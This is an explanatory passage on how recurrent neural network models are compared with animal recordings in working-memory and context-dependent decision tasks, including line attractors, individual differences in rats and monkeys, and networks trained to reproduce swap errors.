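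Modellers have proposed several mechanisms for this task. *Flexible Control of Mutual Inhibition*, by Machens, Romo and Brody, describes a network that uses mutual inhibition, as does the two-unit line attractor of Ságodi and colleagues. The network switches between different dynamics to receive the first stimulus, store it and compare it with the second. This one simple circuit can perform the whole task, but other circuits can as well.

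In *From fixed points to chaos* (2013), Barak, Sussillo and colleagues compared three model circuits with recordings from monkeys. The first was a highly organised line attractor. The second had random connections and chaotic activity, and only its readout was adjusted to the task. The third started with random connections, then received some training of both its recurrent connections and its readout.

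The random network did surprisingly well at the task and at reproducing certain features of the recordings. A random network can store F1 because different stimuli start it on different trajectories, which a suitable readout can distinguish for a while. The partly trained network matched the recordings better, though none of the three reproduced all their features. This ranking makes sense given the mixture that Brody and colleagues observed. Activity in an ideal line attractor changes too little over time, while there is no particular reason to expect a random network to contain neurons that respond to F1 in the same way throughout the delay.

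Barak and colleagues suggest that prefrontal circuits may start out random relative to the task, rely at first on adjusting the readout, and become more organised with practice. If so, neurons with steady responses to F1 should become more common as training continues. Researchers could test this by recording throughout training, whereas Brody and colleagues started recording only after training was complete.

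### Differences between individuals

The comparisons so far treat "the monkey" as a single system. Pagan and colleagues asked whether individual animals that perform equally well use the same mechanism. Their 2025 paper, *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, describes rats trained on an auditory version of context-dependent integration. The rats hear a train of pulses, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. The context determines whether they must report the more common side or the more common pitch.

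Pagan and colleagues start from the formula s · i for the lasting effect of a pulse i, where s is the selection vector. If i₁ and s₁ apply when the pulse is relevant, and i₂ and s₂ when it is irrelevant, the difference between the two contexts is

s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

Here Δ marks the difference between the contexts and a bar marks their average. The term with Δs describes a change in the recurrent dynamics, which Pagan and colleagues call selection vector modulation. The term with Δi describes a change in the input, which they divide into a part along the line attractor (direct input modulation) and a part away from it (indirect input modulation). Any solution of this kind is a combination of these three components.

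The components differ in how quickly they act. With direct input modulation, a relevant pulse might immediately move the state along the line by 1 and an irrelevant one by 0. With selection vector modulation, as in the earlier two-variable example, both pulses first move the state by 0.5, and their effects separate later. After a time t, the relevant pulse has moved it by 1 − 0.5e^(−t) and the irrelevant one by 0.5e^(−t). The two movements are 0.55 and 0.45 after 0.1 time units, and 0.98 and 0.02 after three.

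If a rat's neural activity separates relevant from irrelevant pulses slowly, irrelevant pulses just before the decision should influence its choice almost as much as relevant ones, whereas they should have little influence if the separation is immediate. Pagan and colleagues found that their rats performed uniformly well but differed greatly in both neural activity and behaviour, and that the two varied together as predicted.

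That makes the result more convincing than a difference in neural activity alone, which might not affect how the animal decides. But the speed of separation does not completely identify the mechanism, because indirect input modulation can produce exactly the same time course as selection vector modulation. In the two-variable example, if the dynamics stay fixed at dp/dt = r and context changes the sign of the pulse's effect on r, the state moves along the line in the same way.

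In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024), Fascianelli and colleagues analysed two monkeys doing a task in which a visual cue told them which rule to follow. The monkeys' performance gave no sign that they used different strategies, but the arrangement of stimuli in the state space of their prefrontal activity differed strikingly. This led the researchers to re-examine the behaviour, where they found corresponding differences in reaction times.

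Recurrent networks trained on the task showed similar differences, which were associated with the amount of training. Two animals, or two networks, might therefore differ because one is at a later stage of learning. With only two monkeys, this is just a possible explanation, but it is a reason to match the amount of training as well as the accuracy when comparing an animal with a network.

### Training networks to make the same errors

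Researchers usually train a network to perform a task correctly, then check whether it resembles the animal. In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) instead trained networks to reproduce the errors that people and animals make. In their task, the subject remembers two coloured items. After a delay, a cue indicates one of them, and after a second delay the subject reports its colour. Sometimes the subject reports the other item's colour, which psychologists call a swap error.

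The usual training objectives can't produce such errors. Suppose the two colours are 90 degrees apart on a colour wheel, and the subject swaps them on 10 per cent of trials. A network that minimises the squared error on these responses will learn to output their average, so it will be about 6 degrees from the correct colour on every trial and will never swap the two.

Radmard and colleagues avoided this by adapting the method used to train diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They took a target response, corrupted it with increasing amounts of noise, and trained the network to remove the noise over the time steps of the second delay. The network's output could then settle near either colour, with roughly the intended probabilities. Because this training needs far more trials than any laboratory can collect, they generated the responses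 with a statistical model of swap errors.

Networks trained only to be accurate did not make swap errors, even when the researchers added noise or moved the two items closer together than in training. Removing the noise from a network that did make swap errors restored its accuracy, so its errors depended on noise acting on its learned dynamics.

The networks were compared with published recordings from two monkeys that performed a similar task and mixed up the two items on roughly 10 per cent of trials. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the possible colours of each item form a ring in state space. Before the cue, the rings for the upper and lower items lie in perpendicular planes. During the cue, the planes turn until they are nearly parallel, and they stay that way through the second delay. Parallel planes would allow the same readout to recover the chosen colour for either item.

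Networks trained for accuracy did not reproduce the full alignment. Neither did networks trained with the diffusion method on responses without swaps, so the method alone does not explain the alignment. When the training responses included swaps on 5 to 10 per cent of trials, the planes aligned much as they did in the monkeys. The comparison used only trials with accurate responses, so learning to make errors had changed how the networks represented colours even when they answered correctly.

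In other networks, the cue was a location that varied from trial to trial. These networks reproduced the alignment when swaps were more common between nearby items, as they are in people, but not when the swap rate was constant. For nearby items, the planes were also partly aligned before the cue. Radmard and colleagues therefore predict that animals will make more swap errors on trials where the planes are more aligned before the cue.

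A subject might make an error by attaching the wrong colour to an item while storing it, misunderstanding the cue, or understanding the cue but selecting the wrong item. Applying an analysis that other researchers had used on the monkey data indicated that the networks' errors arose after the cue, as the monkeys' seem to. The diffusion objective may partly build in this agreement, because it applies only to the second delay and requires the output to emerge from noise during that period. A network trained differently to produce the same errors might make them earlier.

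Radmard and colleagues adjusted the statistical model by hand to produce typical swap errors, rather than fitting it to any subject's responses. Their networks therefore can't yet explain why individuals err differently. With enough data from each animal, one could train a separate network for each and compare the networks' mechanisms. This would be a natural next step for rats like those Pagan and colleagues studied.

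For the vibration task, the monkeys' errors would provide little training data. At 95 per cent accuracy, with ten trials for each of six pairs, the expected number of errors is about three in 60 trials. Even a network that reproduced these errors perfectly could give either answer for (40, 25) unless the data included the monkeys' responses to new pairs.
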